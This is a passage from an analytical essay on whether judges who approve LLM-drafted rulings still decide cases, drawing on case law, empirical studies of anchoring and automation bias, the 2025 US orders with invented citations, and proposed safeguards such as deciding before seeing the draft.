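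People also care which part of the work AI does. Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, asked 269 Lithuanians how much automation would produce the fairest verdicts at each stage of a case. Forty per cent chose an intermediate level for gathering information, but at most 21 per cent chose that level for analysing the information, choosing a decision or carrying it out. Lawyers were especially wary of automating the last stage, which included writing up the verdict. This suggests some resistance even to judge-first drafting, although the sample was not representative and the questions were abstract.

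None of this evidence comes from a direct test of LLM drafting. A judge who consults a risk score or a recommended sentence is in a different position from one who receives a complete draft of a thirty-page ruling. On present evidence, Sumption's prediction holds for decisions made by machines alone and seems mostly wrong for decisions that a judge reviews. His phrase "seem to come from" may matter a lot, because a signed AI draft seems to come from a judge unless someone tells the parties that AI drafted it.

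### Whose acceptance?

Human review reassures some groups more than others. In the newer experiments by Chen and colleagues, it closed the whole gap for White and conservative participants but only part of it for Black liberals. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, NJB's seminar announcement about the research, adds that Black participants saw less difference between human and robot courts to begin with. This fits a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), in which people were generally averse to AI judges but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of them more than the majority did. People who expect human judges to be prejudiced have less reason to be reassured when one reviews an AI's work.

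Fine and colleagues also describe Black participants as more open to AI in court, but the study's legitimacy ratings don't show this. Black participants gave an average rating of 3.30, compared with 3.21 for White and 3.19 for Hispanic participants, but these averages include ratings of the judge who used no AI. The effect of AI on legitimacy did not differ significantly by race.

Courts need people to accept their decisions, because officials can't force compliance with every order. For example, if a court refuses a mother permission to move away with her daughter, it relies on her to stay, and if it grants permission, it relies on her to send the girl back for the holidays. A court that expects widespread resistance to AI drafts therefore has a good reason to adopt them slowly, even if the resistance is mistaken.

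But acceptance alone can't justify a practice. Many people once accepted all-male juries, but that didn't make those juries fair to the women they tried. Most people's approval also doesn't answer the father's objection, because he is the one losing time with his daughter. And people who don't know that AI drafted a ruling haven't accepted AI drafting, even if they are content with the courts.

The experiments raise a more specific doubt. If a brief review reassures people as much as a careful one, their acceptance is weak evidence that the judge did any work. A court could gain that acceptance while giving its judges only ninety seconds for each draft. Chen and colleagues call the danger "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

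## Does a judge who approves an AI draft still decide?

Whether a judge who approves an AI draft has really decided the case depends on how much of the investigating and weighing she did before signing. A court can't tell this from her signature, or from public acceptance if even a cursory review reassures most people.

### Law clerks and software

The best defence of AI drafting is that judges already sign drafts by law clerks, who are often only a year or two out of law school. Few people would say the clerk decided the case. If a judge can adopt a beginner's draft and still decide the case, it is not obvious why a better draft from a machine should change that.

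Kralik, the retired Los Angeles judge, answers by describing the research attorneys who worked for him. He discarded some of their work because he didn't need "a third bad brief" after the parties' two. Others earned his trust, and the last of them learned his views so well that she approached cases as he would. A judge who has corrected a clerk's drafts for a year knows where that clerk tends to go wrong. An AI tool can copy a judge's style from samples, but that may make its drafts harder to check, since people probably read less critically when a text sounds like their own writing.

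A judge can also ignore or reassign a clerk whose work is poor. With software, the court chooses the tool for every judge, and a judge who distrusts it can only refuse to use it. Kralik wants courts to guarantee at least the right to refuse it, though that right may not help a judge much if colleagues clear twice as many cases with the tool.

Different clerks make different mistakes, but a shared system can misread the rule on knock-on delays in every passenger's case. The court and the litigants may also share errors, because Learned Hand's tool runs on models from the companies whose chatbots many litigants use. If the passenger's chatbot overlooks the argument about spare crews, the court's system may overlook it for the same reason, leaving nobody in the case who has thought of it. Clerks who consult the same models can make the same mistakes, so their advantage is shrinking.

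In some ways software is a better assistant than a clerk. For example, a judge can change one fact and rerun the software, whereas a clerk would be influenced by remembering the first version. But a clerk who needs two days for a draft can't produce more drafts than the judge has time to read, so clerks' slowness has protected judges' review of drafts without anyone planning it. Software that needs two minutes for a draft can produce more than the judge can read.

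The comparison with clerks therefore justifies AI drafting only for judges who check the drafts as closely as they would check a new clerk's. A judge who signs a draft unread hasn't weighed the case, whether a clerk or an AI wrote it. Some judges probably do sign clerks' drafts unread, which is a reason to worry about those drafts too.

### What courts have said about borrowed text

Courts have considered borrowed text in cases where the losing side objected that the judge had copied from the winner. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a woman sued a city in North Carolina for hiring a man instead of her as recreation director. The trial judge announced that she had won and asked her lawyer to write detailed findings. This was judge-first drafting, but the drafter represented one side. The US Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt such findings word for word, because a lawyer who knows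 he has won may exaggerate, but it held that even these findings are the court's own. It saw no reason to doubt that the findings in this case reflected the judge's conclusions, since he had outlined them first, let the city respond, and changed much of the lawyer's draft.

The copying was more blatant in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a case about a child who suffered brain damage at birth. The trial judge's reasons ran to 368 paragraphs, and he had taken 321 of them almost word for word from the family's submissions without saying so. Canada's Supreme Court began by presuming that he had done his job. It then asked whether a reasonable person would conclude from the copying that he had not put his mind to the issues. It thought not, partly because he had rejected some of the family's main arguments. (It overturned much of his ruling anyway, for ordinary legal mistakes.)

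In *Crinion v. IG Markets* (2013), a spread-betting firm sued two customers, and the judge wrote his judgment into the electronic copy of the firm's closing submissions. As a result, the firm's barrister had written 94 per cent of the words. The English Court of Appeal called this "thoroughly bad practice" but let the judgment stand, because the judge's additions dealt with the customers' main points well enough to show that he had considered them.

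All three courts looked in the text for signs that the judge had brought an independent mind to the case. They checked whether the judge had added, changed or rejected anything, and whether the losing side's arguments got a reply. Those are good signs when one party wrote the text, but they are nearly useless for an AI draft. Such a draft replies to both sides and rejects some of the winner's arguments before any judge has opened it, so a judge could sign it unread and still pass the test.

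The Supreme Court set a related rule in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), where livestock dealers in Kansas City complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had capped their charges without hearing or reading the evidence. The Court held that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary did not have to attend the hearing, and assistants could collect and sift the evidence, but he had to consider it himself before deciding. By that standard an AI summary is acceptable, but a judge who signs the flight ruling without reading the log or a summary of it has not heard the case.

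However, the rule is almost impossible to enforce. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Supreme Court said that the dealers should never have been allowed to question the Secretary about how he had studied the record. It compared him to a judge, who can't be questioned this way either. There is good reason for that protection, since every losing party would otherwise want to cross-examine the judge. But it also means that outsiders can't check whether judges who approve AI drafts have done their duty.

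A more useful test is whether the judge would have signed the opposite draft. Suppose the system had produced an equally fluent ruling for the airline. A judge who had made up her own mind in favour of the passenger would send it back. If she would have signed it too, the draft determined the result. Even in the relocation case, where either result may be defensible, a judge who would have signed either draft has not weighed the girl's interests herself. A court could run this test on old cases by giving half of its judges one draft and half the opposite. No court seems to have published such an experiment, so the evidence has to come from related fields.

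### First suggestions

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that experiments have found anchoring in professional judges as well as in laypeople. In one of the best-known experiments, 167 federal magistrate judges read about a man badly injured by a truck and set his damages. Some first had to rule on a hopeless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for federal court. They awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000. In a German experiment, legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number chose about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a low one.

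These findings carry over most directly to the figures in a draft, such as a sum of money or a prison term. A draft also gives reasons. These could strengthen its pull, because the judge sees one side of the argument fully worked out, or weaken it, because she can test them. The judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Invisible judgments*, is more concerned about the small framing choices behind every ruling, which she calls "micro-judgments". A badly designed AI tool can hide them. In the flight case, describing the delay as a staffing problem instead of a weather problem is one such choice, and a judge could spend an hour checking the times without noticing it.

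In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether the timing of AI advice affects people's judgments. In one experiment, 150 people in Spain assessed the guilt of three defendants from seven witness statements each, with help from what they took to be an AI system. The system was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. One group saw its assessment before giving their own, and the other saw it afterwards. In this and a second experiment, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly if they saw it first. The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, but this is probably the closest anyone has come to comparing judges who start from an AI draft with judges who decide before seeing one.

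Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. This looks like automation bias, but an official might reasonably consider an 18 per cent chance high enough to justify caution.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, however, conclude that studies of American courts do not suggest over-reliance on algorithmic advice. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, some judges received a risk score and a recommendation before they decided on pretrial release. Those given a score followed the recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but they made as many mistakes about who would reoffend as judges without one. Other studies found that judges often overruled the scores, and in one the scores'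 influence declined over the years.

Judges' willingness to disregard risk scores is only mildly reassuring about AI drafts. Ignoring a score creates no extra work for a judge, since she has to write her own order either way. If she rejects a thirty-page draft, she has to spend a day or more writing a replacement, and there may be forty other drafts in the queue. Judges who have felt free to disregard a risk score may therefore still sign drafts they have doubts about.

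### A checklist for debt cases

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used an LLM on real court files. The files concerned default judgments, which a court grants to a creditor when the defendant never responds. Staff at the Los Angeles court receive as many as 30,000 such requests from debt collectors each year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The paper's audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment found that it should have refused outright in 4 per cent, awarded less in 10 per cent, and required the creditor to correct its papers first in 32 per cent. Anyone who compares AI drafts with careful human work should remember that much human work is this quick and error-prone.

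Worledge and colleagues built a tool that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and links to the lines in the file that support its answer. They gave 66 law students twelve cases each and randomly gave some of them the tool. It raised accuracy on the average requirement by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time by about a quarter. Students with the tool caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without it got right.

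The results for catching faulty claims were more mixed. When a creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, students with the tool noticed 94 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent without it. When the papers did not prove who had owned the debt, both groups noticed only half the time. There were 18 faults of the first type and six of the second, so these rates are imprecise.

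Worledge and colleagues think tools like this help most where checking an answer is quicker than finding it. In the flight case, checking is quick because a link can lead straight to the line "awaiting crew" in the log. A finding that the mother is truthful can't be checked this way, because no line in the file settles it. They also cite research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. An AI draft is a long free-form explanation, so the experiment is better evidence for checklists with links than for finished rulings.

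### Two orders that skipped review

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained invented material, and both later confirmed that someone on their staff had used AI. One was an opinion by Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, in a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix. According to a letter from Senator Charles Grassley (2025), chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, quoted passages that did not appear in the cited decisions, and reported that other courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had in fact dismissed. Neals (2025) said that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, which his chambers did not allow.

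The other was a temporary order by Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, in a case about a state law that restricts diversity programmes in schools and colleges. In a separate letter, Grassley (2025) wrote that the order named people who were not parties, misquoted the law, and cited statements from four people who appear nowhere in the case. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant".

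Both judges wrote that their staff had mistakenly entered an early draft in the court's record before the usual rounds of review. Neither said whether he had read the draft. If their accounts are right, no careful reviewer missed the AI's errors in either case, because no proper review took place. But both drafts went out as court orders, and nothing in them showed that they had skipped the usual review.

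The defendants' lawyers found the mistakes within two days in Mississippi and about three weeks in New Jersey. Wingate wrote that he had called the errors "clerical" because they did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result. His explanation is hard to accept because the order cited four people who had no part in the case.

Wingate now has a second clerk check every draft and attach a printout of every case it cites. Neals has put his ban on generative AI in writing. Their new rules resemble the interim guidance that federal judges received that same July, which recommends verifying everything an AI system produces and cautions against delegating decisions to it (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). Such checks should catch invented cases, but a draft can pass them all without the judge having formed a view. In October 2026 an appeals court vacated a later injunction that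 Wingate had issued in the same case and reassigned the case, according to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026).

### How many wrong rulings would a judge sign?

Anyone who looked up the sources could see the mistakes in those orders. Williams (2026), who works at a New York appeals court, calls them errors of commission in *From Process to Evidence* and contrasts them with errors of omission, such as leaving out a binding precedent or an important fact. Williams argues that reviewing a draft can't reveal an omission even in principle, because nothing in the text points to it and the reviewer would have to redo the work. This goes slightly too far, because a judge who has read the passenger's letter will notice if the draft ignores half of it. But a judge who starts with the draft and checks only what it contains probably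 won't.

Williams also points out that research on legal AI has not measured how often reviewers catch the AI's mistakes, although courts' rules depend on reviewers catching them. A hypothetical example shows why this rate matters. Suppose judges working alone would get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. An AI system drafts rulings for the same cases and gets 100 wrong, 60 through errors in the text and 40 through omissions. The judges then review the drafts, either hurriedly or carefully. Careful judges also mistakenly change a few drafts that were right.

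| | Hurried review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the text caught (of 60) | 18 | 48 |
| Omissions caught (of 40) | 2 | 12 |
| Correct drafts spoiled | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong rulings signed | 80 | 49 |

In general, if the drafts contain *E* wrong rulings, the judges catch a share *d* of them and spoil *s* correct ones, then

wrong rulings signed = *E* × (1 − *d*) + *s*.

Careful judges here catch 60 per cent of the wrong drafts and end up about as accurate as they would have been alone, so they gain only time. Hurried judges catch 20 per cent and sign 30 more wrong rulings than they would have without drafts. Leaving aside the spoiled drafts, judges have to catch half of the errors to be as accurate as they would have been alone.

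If the drafts are better, and the system gets only 40 of the 1,000 wrong, a judge who signs everything unread already makes fewer mistakes than a judge working alone. Review can still help, but accuracy no longer depends on it. So if the drafts are good, someone who cares only about results needn't worry much about whether judges are really deciding. The reason to worry would have to be something else a litigant may want from a judge, such as a hearing.

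Careful review is also harder to keep up when most drafts are good. With 40 errors in 1,000, a judge would read about 24 sound drafts for every bad one. Most people stop looking closely at a machine that is nearly always right, so *d* may fall as *E* does.

### Deciding before the draft arrives

The most direct safeguard is to make the judge decide first. In *AI in Chambers*, Scott Schlegel (2025), an appeal judge in Louisiana, sets out a routine that starts with the court reading the briefs and the record without any AI. An AI tool then summarises the case without proposing a result, and the court tests its understanding by asking for the best argument on each side. The tool drafts only after the court has settled its position, and a person then checks every factual statement against the record. In *The Order of Work*, Schlegel proposes building this sequence into the software, so that the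 drafting tools stay locked until someone has certified an initial analysis and the judge has set the direction.

The lock is a good idea, but certifying may become a formality. A clerk can certify instead of the judge, although the judge must still review the record and discuss the case before drafting begins.

When a judge decides before the AI drafts, the draft can't anchor the decision, but the judge's own first impression still can. Schlegel warns in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* that AI tools tend to build an argument for whatever conclusion the question implies. A judge whose first impression is wrong will therefore get a good opinion in support of it. ADR Services, a private dispute-resolution firm with which Kralik is affiliated, avoids this by forbidding its arbitrators to delegate even the drafting of an award to AI. New York's court advisers say a judge may delegate drafting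 but not judgment. Their rule makes sense only if writing the reasons isn't part of judging, which is doubtful in hard cases.

A compromise would keep the AI's independent draft but hide it. The judge reads the papers, records a result and a sentence of explanation, and only then opens the draft. Take the same invented figures, with judges wrong in 5 per cent of cases and drafts wrong in 10 per cent, and suppose that each case has two possible results and that the two make their mistakes independently. They will disagree in

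(0.05 × 0.90) + (0.95 × 0.10) = 14 per cent

of cases, and both will be wrong in only 0.5 per cent. The judge can spend her extra time on the 140 disagreements, and only five wrong rulings will slip through because she and the system agreed. Real mistakes won't be fully independent, since a misleading file can mislead both, so the true figure would be higher. The arrangement also saves less time than AI-first drafting. But for the flight case, where the papers take ten minutes, it gives up little.

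### A draft for each side

A court could instead have the system write a ruling for each party and let the judge choose. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on 450 people reporting illegal posts on a mock social network. They had to choose which provision of German criminal law each post broke. One group got a single suggestion from an AI system with a reason, another got arguments for and against several provisions, and a third got no help. People given arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than people given a single suggestion when the AI was wrong, but those given a single suggestion were faster when it was right. The single suggestion did not improve the reasons people wrote for their choices, and sometimes made them worse than those of people with no help.

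The participants were laypeople classifying short posts, so we shouldn't expect the same effect in a two-day custody case. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because a judge with two good drafts can't agree with both and has to work out where they differ. In the relocation case, she would see that one draft relies on the mother's promises and the other on the cancelled visits, and she would have to decide which she believes. The drawbacks are that she has twice as much to read, both drafts may leave out the same point, and a well-written draft can make a hopeless argument look respectable.

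### Making agreement cost something

When AI writes the first draft, a judge can agree by signing it, but disagreeing takes her a day. A court can narrow this gap in effort by requiring a judge who adopts a draft to write a short note in her own words, naming the point that decided the case and the evidence she checked. An appeal court could read the note. In the flight case, it might be two sentences on why a storm doesn't excuse a late crew, and a judge who had missed that question would have trouble writing them.

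Notes that judges must write when approving a draft tend to become formulaic. Within a year many would probably read "I have reviewed the file and agree", and some judges would ask the AI to write them. The requirement works better if judges have to write something that the draft does not contain, such as the losing side's best argument.

A court could test its judges' review directly by mixing drafts with known mistakes into their work. Airports test luggage screeners this way, by occasionally projecting the image of a fictional weapon onto a bag. The drafts should preferably concern cases that ended long ago, so that no real litigant is at risk, and some of the mistakes should be omissions. If the judges caught 24 of 40 mistakes, the court would have an estimated detection rate of 60 per cent, give or take 15 points, which is the figure Williams finds missing. The tests would also keep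 judges alert, since any draft might be one. Judges may resent them, and a minister should not see individual scores, because they could be used as a pretext for removing a judge. Figures for the whole court would be enough to decide whether its review works.

### Time and outside eyes

None of this helps a judge who has no time. In a seven-hour day, a judge can decide 42 flight cases at ten minutes each, or sign 280 at ninety seconds each. A court that counts rulings per judge will push her towards the higher number, whatever its guidelines say about careful review. A limit on how many drafts a judge may approve in a day is crude but easy to enforce, and unlike a note or a tick-box, it can't become a formality. It also gives up some of the speed that made AI attractive. The Los Angeles students were both faster and more accurate with the tool, which suggests that a court needn't lose all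 of that speed.

Disclosure helps because it prompts the parties to check the ruling. They know the case best and have a strong reason to look for mistakes, and in both of the 2025 cases a party's lawyers found them. If a ruling were labeled as AI-assisted, the parties would know to look harder. Telling them what the judge did, for instance that she read both letters before opening the draft, would be more useful. Kralik also wants litigants to have access to the same tools as the court, as they do with legal databases, so that they can check the judge's work. The passenger could then run the flight file through the system himself and see whether the output mentions spare crews.

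But disclosure helps only if someone on the losing side reads it. In the Los Angeles debt cases, only 6 per cent of defendants respond. For the rest, only the court's own reviewers will ever check the draft.

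## Does the answer depend on the kind of case?

Careful review takes time, and a court that spends a day on every 400-euro claim will have few days left for custody disputes. One response is for judges to use AI drafts freely in routine disputes and not at all in the rest. The flight case would then start from an AI draft and the relocation case wouldn't. That seems right for those two, but they differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters, and most cases fall somewhere between them.

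### From pensions to life support

Geoffrey Vos, who doubts that a machine can be an independent tribunal, has developed this view in several speeches as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. In *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, Vos (2024) arranged decisions along a spectrum. At one end are broadly mechanical decisions, such as calculating a pension or the damages for an injury. In the middle are complex legal questions, where an AI system may soon take minutes to write a judgment that a judge would need days or weeks to check. At the other end are "peculiarly human" cases. His examples were whether to take a child from its parents, whether to switch off a life support machine, whether provocation makes a murder less serious, and how to sentence someone who pleads emotional mitigation.

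Vos thought that decisions at the far end of the spectrum depend on empathy, which machines lack, and that most people would find it inconceivable for a machine to make them or perhaps even to assist with them. But he expected courts to move along the spectrum anyway because of cost. Once a system has proved reliable, few litigants will want to wait months for a human to repeat its work.

Vos did not claim to know where to draw the line. He considered a right to "material human consideration" of decisions that need empathy, but admitted that courts would then have to argue about which decisions those are. Six months later, in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025), he conceded that he had perhaps been too definite, because some people may prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a custody or end-of-life decision. The father in the relocation case could be one of them, if he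 suspects that judges sympathise with mothers. Vos also recalled a school debate in which most people thought the public would never accept speed cameras.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued for England and Wales in October 2026, says that AI will support judicial decision-making but not replace it. That distinction applies equally to pension and custody disputes, so it doesn't help a court decide which kinds of case are suitable for AI drafting.

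### Compensation for injuries

Injury compensation is the strongest candidate for cases that can be decided mechanically. In April 2026, a group of French academics from Le Club des Juristes, a legal think tank, recommended in a report that courts consider using algorithmic systems, including AI, in compensation cases. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, said that the report had bolstered his own views. He relayed its argument that setting damages is largely an algorithmic exercise once the machine has access to every relevant recent ruling. Petitprez and Bigot, in *Standard humain ou standardisation algorithmique de l’évaluation du dommage corporel ?*, write that such algorithms automatically read past rulings, calculate probabilities, and give a range of compensation for each type of loss.

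One attraction of using AI is speed. In the 2025 speech *What a difference a year makes* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), Vos contrasted the couple of minutes an AI would need with a wait of perhaps two years for a judge. Another attraction is consistency, because a range based on past awards would not depend on which figure a judge saw first.

But the calculation can start only after the facts are settled. Suppose a surveyor with a back injury earns 40,000 euros a year and has twenty working years left. Her doctor says she will never work again, and the insurer's doctor says she will recover in a year. Her lost earnings are then either 800,000 euros or 40,000, before any adjustment for early payment, and the court can't use past awards to decide which doctor to believe. A range based on past awards also repeats their errors, so if courts have always undervalued unpaid housework, the range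 will undervalue it too. The proposal is therefore persuasive for the last step, where lawyers already use published scales, but much less so for the steps before it.

### Twelve British judges

In *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen report on three hour-long discussions they held in 2025 with a total of twelve British judges: five from the UK Supreme Court, one from the Court of Appeal, five from the High Court and one from a county court. The judges described how they work now, which tasks they thought AI might take over, and where they thought a human had to lead. One researcher coded the transcripts for common themes.

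One judge could accept a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool for a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but struggled to see any role for AI in deciding whether to send someone to prison or take their children into care. Another judge imagined society concluding that a human must decide care cases as a matter of principle, even if AI would decide them better. The judges also recognised that people might no longer hold this view after fifteen years of AI deciding everything else.

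They also drew distinctions unrelated to the size of the dispute. One was happy for AI to grant extensions of time, because a mistake there can be reversed. Another said a trial judge could not rely on AI to set out the facts, because they may depend on who is telling the truth, whereas on appeal it is "extremely tedious" to set out facts that a lower court has already found. On sentencing, they disagreed with Vos's spectrum and with one another. Some thought AI could recommend sentences, and one thought human involvement does harm for most minor offences, because each judge's preferences affect the result.

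The £500 car dispute involves little money, but it is a less obvious candidate for AI because such cases often depend on what was said in a conversation. The seller says he warned the buyer about the gearbox, and the buyer says he didn't. A judge who mostly handles cases of this sort called finding the facts the main part of the job, and put it "very much on the human side of the boundary". Eleven of the twelve judges sit in courts that seldom hear £500 disputes, which may make them more willing to give such cases to AI.

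### Six features and four cases

Vos acknowledged that legal decision-making involves many spectrums. At least six features seem to matter, and two further invented cases help to tell them apart.

In the sentencing case, a warehouse worker with no criminal record has admitted stealing goods worth 9,000 euros. He looks after his disabled father. The guidelines give a range of six to eighteen months in prison. The judge may suspend the sentence, in which case the worker goes to prison only if he offends again. The AI draft proposes ten months, to be served immediately, which is typical for such a theft.

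In the suppression case, police stopped a driver, searched the boot and found a gun. The officer testifies that the driver agreed to the search, but the driver says he refused. If the judge believes the driver, the search was unlawful, the court must exclude the gun, and the prosecution will probably collapse. The Los Angeles contract names motions like this one.

| | Flight | Relocation | Sentencing | Suppression |
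|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | 400 euros | Where a girl grows up | Months in prison | Whether the prosecution continues |
| Discretion | None | Wide | Within a range | Little |
| Disputed testimony | None | Yes | Little | Yes |
| New law | Possibly | Seldom | Seldom | Sometimes |
| State is a party | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Undoing a mistake | Easy on paper | Hard | Impossible after prison | Hard |

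High stakes make mistakes more serious, so by themselves they favour whoever makes fewer mistakes. They are a stronger reason to give a case more time, which AI drafts in other cases can free up. If a court hears 1,000 flight claims a year and a draft cuts the judge's work on each from an hour to ten minutes, the court saves about 830 hours. That is nearly 120 working days, enough for almost thirty more relocation cases at four days each.

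Discretion matters because it removes the usual checks. When the law allows several results, nobody can show that the one in the draft is wrong, and an appeal court won't interfere just because it would have chosen differently. Whether the draft proposes ten months in prison or a suspended sentence, that result may therefore stand unless the sentencing judge decides for herself. In the flight case, an appeal court can say that the ruling got the law wrong.

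When testimony is disputed, an AI system has only the transcript to work from. It can detect that a police officer's testimony contradicts his written report, which a tired judge may miss. But it has not watched him testify, and it may also favor officers' accounts if most of the rulings it was trained on did. People are not especially good at spotting liars, so watching the witness may help less than judges think. A stronger reason for the judge to decide first is that higher courts defer to her on who was telling the truth, because they assume she was in the room and made up her own mind. If she adopted the draft's finding, they would be deferring to a system that never saw the witness.

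The state's involvement also matters because a ministry that runs the drafting system would have an interest in the outcome of cases where the state is on one side. In the suppression case, for example, the court has to decide whether the police broke the law. Vos called judicial decision-making "the last line of defence for the liberty of the individual", and both he and the British judges used the example of taking children into care, where the state is also on one side. In the relocation case, by contrast, both sides are parents, and the court can't leave the family alone by refusing to act.

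Whether a mistake can be undone depends on practice as well as law. The airline could repay 400 euros in a day, but a passenger who has lost wrongly won't spend 1,000 euros on an appeal, so in practice his loss is permanent. The girl can move back after two years, but she can't get back the school time or the Wednesdays with her father that she missed. In many American courts the driver can appeal only after a conviction, possibly from prison.

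The suppression case fits Vos's spectrum badly. The spectrum would place it near the mechanical end, because it calls for little empathy and the judge has little legal discretion once she has decided whom to believe. Yet it is a poor case for AI-first drafting, because the testimony is disputed and one party is the state, a powerful party whose conduct the court is supposed to check. These two features also call for different safeguards: the disputed testimony is a reason for the judge to record her findings before she sees a draft, and the state's involvement is a reason to keep the government away from the software.

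Many cases contain both kinds of work. In the relocation case, there is no reason to object if AI drafts the history of the proceedings, or works out a holiday timetable once the judge has decided where the girl will live. One of the British judges wanted AI to draft the three-quarters of a judgment that recites the facts, the law and the arguments, leaving the judge to add the decision. That division is sensible on appeal. At trial, the recital of facts often decides the case, so the judge would have to limit the AI to facts that both sides accept.

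### When a judge should depart from a rule

General rules sometimes give a bad result in a case that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. Aristotle called the correction of such results equity. Equity differs from mercy, though people often treat the two together. Someone who asks for equity claims to be owed a different result because the rule was never meant for a case like theirs, while someone who asks for mercy may admit that they deserve the full penalty and still ask for less.

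A judge has no general permission to ignore rules she dislikes, but departing from a rule is part of her duty when the law itself gives her the power, such as when she may suspend a sentence, excuse a missed deadline or refuse to apply another state's law on grounds of public policy. A judge who never considers suspending a sentence is leaving out part of the law, not applying it more strictly. One of the British judges thought the job included noticing when logic was leading to a result that looked wrong, and finding a "practical, humane result" if possible.

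A draft could make departures less likely because it will tend to propose what courts usually do, and because a judge who wants something else has to write the justification herself. In the car accident experiment, two of the judges refused to apply the damages cap, but neither model ever did. No study seems to have directly tested whether drafts reduce departures. A well-designed draft might increase them by reminding a hurried judge that she may suspend the sentence and that the worker's father depends on him.

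A court could make fewer justified departures from sentencing guidelines without noticing. In an invented example of 1,000 sentencing decisions, the guideline sentence is right for 950 defendants and a lighter one is right for 50.

| | Judges alone | Judges with AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter sentence when it was right (of 50) | 35 | 15 |
| Lighter sentence when it was wrong (of 950) | 60 | 5 |
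| Total mistakes | 75 | 40 |

The drafts nearly halve the number of mistakes, so they would do well in an evaluation that counted only the total. But defendants with unusual circumstances are now less than half as likely to get the right sentence. Someone who cares about equal treatment could fairly point to the 60 people whom judges let off too lightly, perhaps because they were articulate or good-looking. That doesn't help the worker, though, and a court should count the two kinds of mistake separately to see what it is giving up.

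Vos also argued that machines cannot show mercy. When AI writes the first draft, a judge still signs the decision, so the practical worry is whether she will consider showing mercy. Mercy may also require that she want to grant it, which is hard to reconcile with approving a stock paragraph expressing compassion.

Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, distinguished equitable justice, which relies on a judge's moral discretion, from codified justice, which favours standardisation over discretion. They predicted that AI adjudication would both encourage and benefit from a turn towards codified justice, because AI adjudication offers efficiency and at least an appearance of impartiality. They expected the effect to be greatest in areas such as criminal justice and appeals, where people often consider discretion essential.

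If Re and Solow-Niederman are right, courts can't sort their cases just once, because the tool will change which cases look mechanical. A parliament that wanted faster custody rulings could replace "the best interests of the child" with a points system, and the relocation case would then look much like the flight case. Re and Solow-Niederman wrote before LLMs could draft rulings, and an LLM can apply an open standard without anyone turning it into points. But technology isn't the only source of pressure to codify. One of the British judges observed that the whole point of sentencing guidelines was to reduce subjectivity, and those guidelines came from people who wanted fairer sentences. Codification can be a good reform, but making cases easier for software to process would be a bad reason for it.

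### If every judge starts from the same draft

Vos feared that the law's development would be "stultified" if machines took all the decisions. D'Amato had the same worry about his computer, but an LLM can produce a new argument on request, so the danger now is uniformity. Judges disagree about whether a late crew excuses an airline, and this helps the appeal court that eventually settles the question, because it can compare several answers, each worked out by someone who believed it, and see what happened when courts applied them. If every trial judge adopts the same AI-drafted paragraph, the appeal court has no other answers to compare.

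Higher courts use several judges for a similar reason. "You are more likely to be right with five judges over one", one of the British judges remarked, and another presumed there would be no point in a panel of AIs. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a question has one right answer, and each of five judges has a 70 per cent chance of finding it independently. The chance that at least three of them find it is

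10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

If all five judges on a panel follow a draft that has the same 70 per cent chance of being right as each of them, the panel is no more accurate than one judge alone. The draft would have to be right 84 per cent of the time to match a majority of the five deciding independently. Real judges share an education and read the same briefs, so the panel's advantage is smaller than this, but it still depends on the judges thinking separately.

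Most routine cases seem unaffected. Once an appeal court has settled the question about late crews, nobody gains from having fifty judges work it out again, and a shared draft will spread the answer faster than a law report. Courts could therefore let the system propose results when the question is settled, and have it set out the competing answers without choosing between them when the question is open.

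Cases that look routine sometimes make new law. In *Germanwings v. Henning* (2014), a passenger claimed 250 euros under the EU's rule on delays of three hours or more. His plane had touched down two hours and 58 minutes late and reached its parking position three hours and three minutes late. The EU's Court of Justice had to decide what "arrival" means, and ruled that a plane arrives when one of its doors opens. A drafting system that treated touchdown as arrival could have rejected the claim, and a judge who checked only the arithmetic would have found no error.

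### Who decides that a case is simple?

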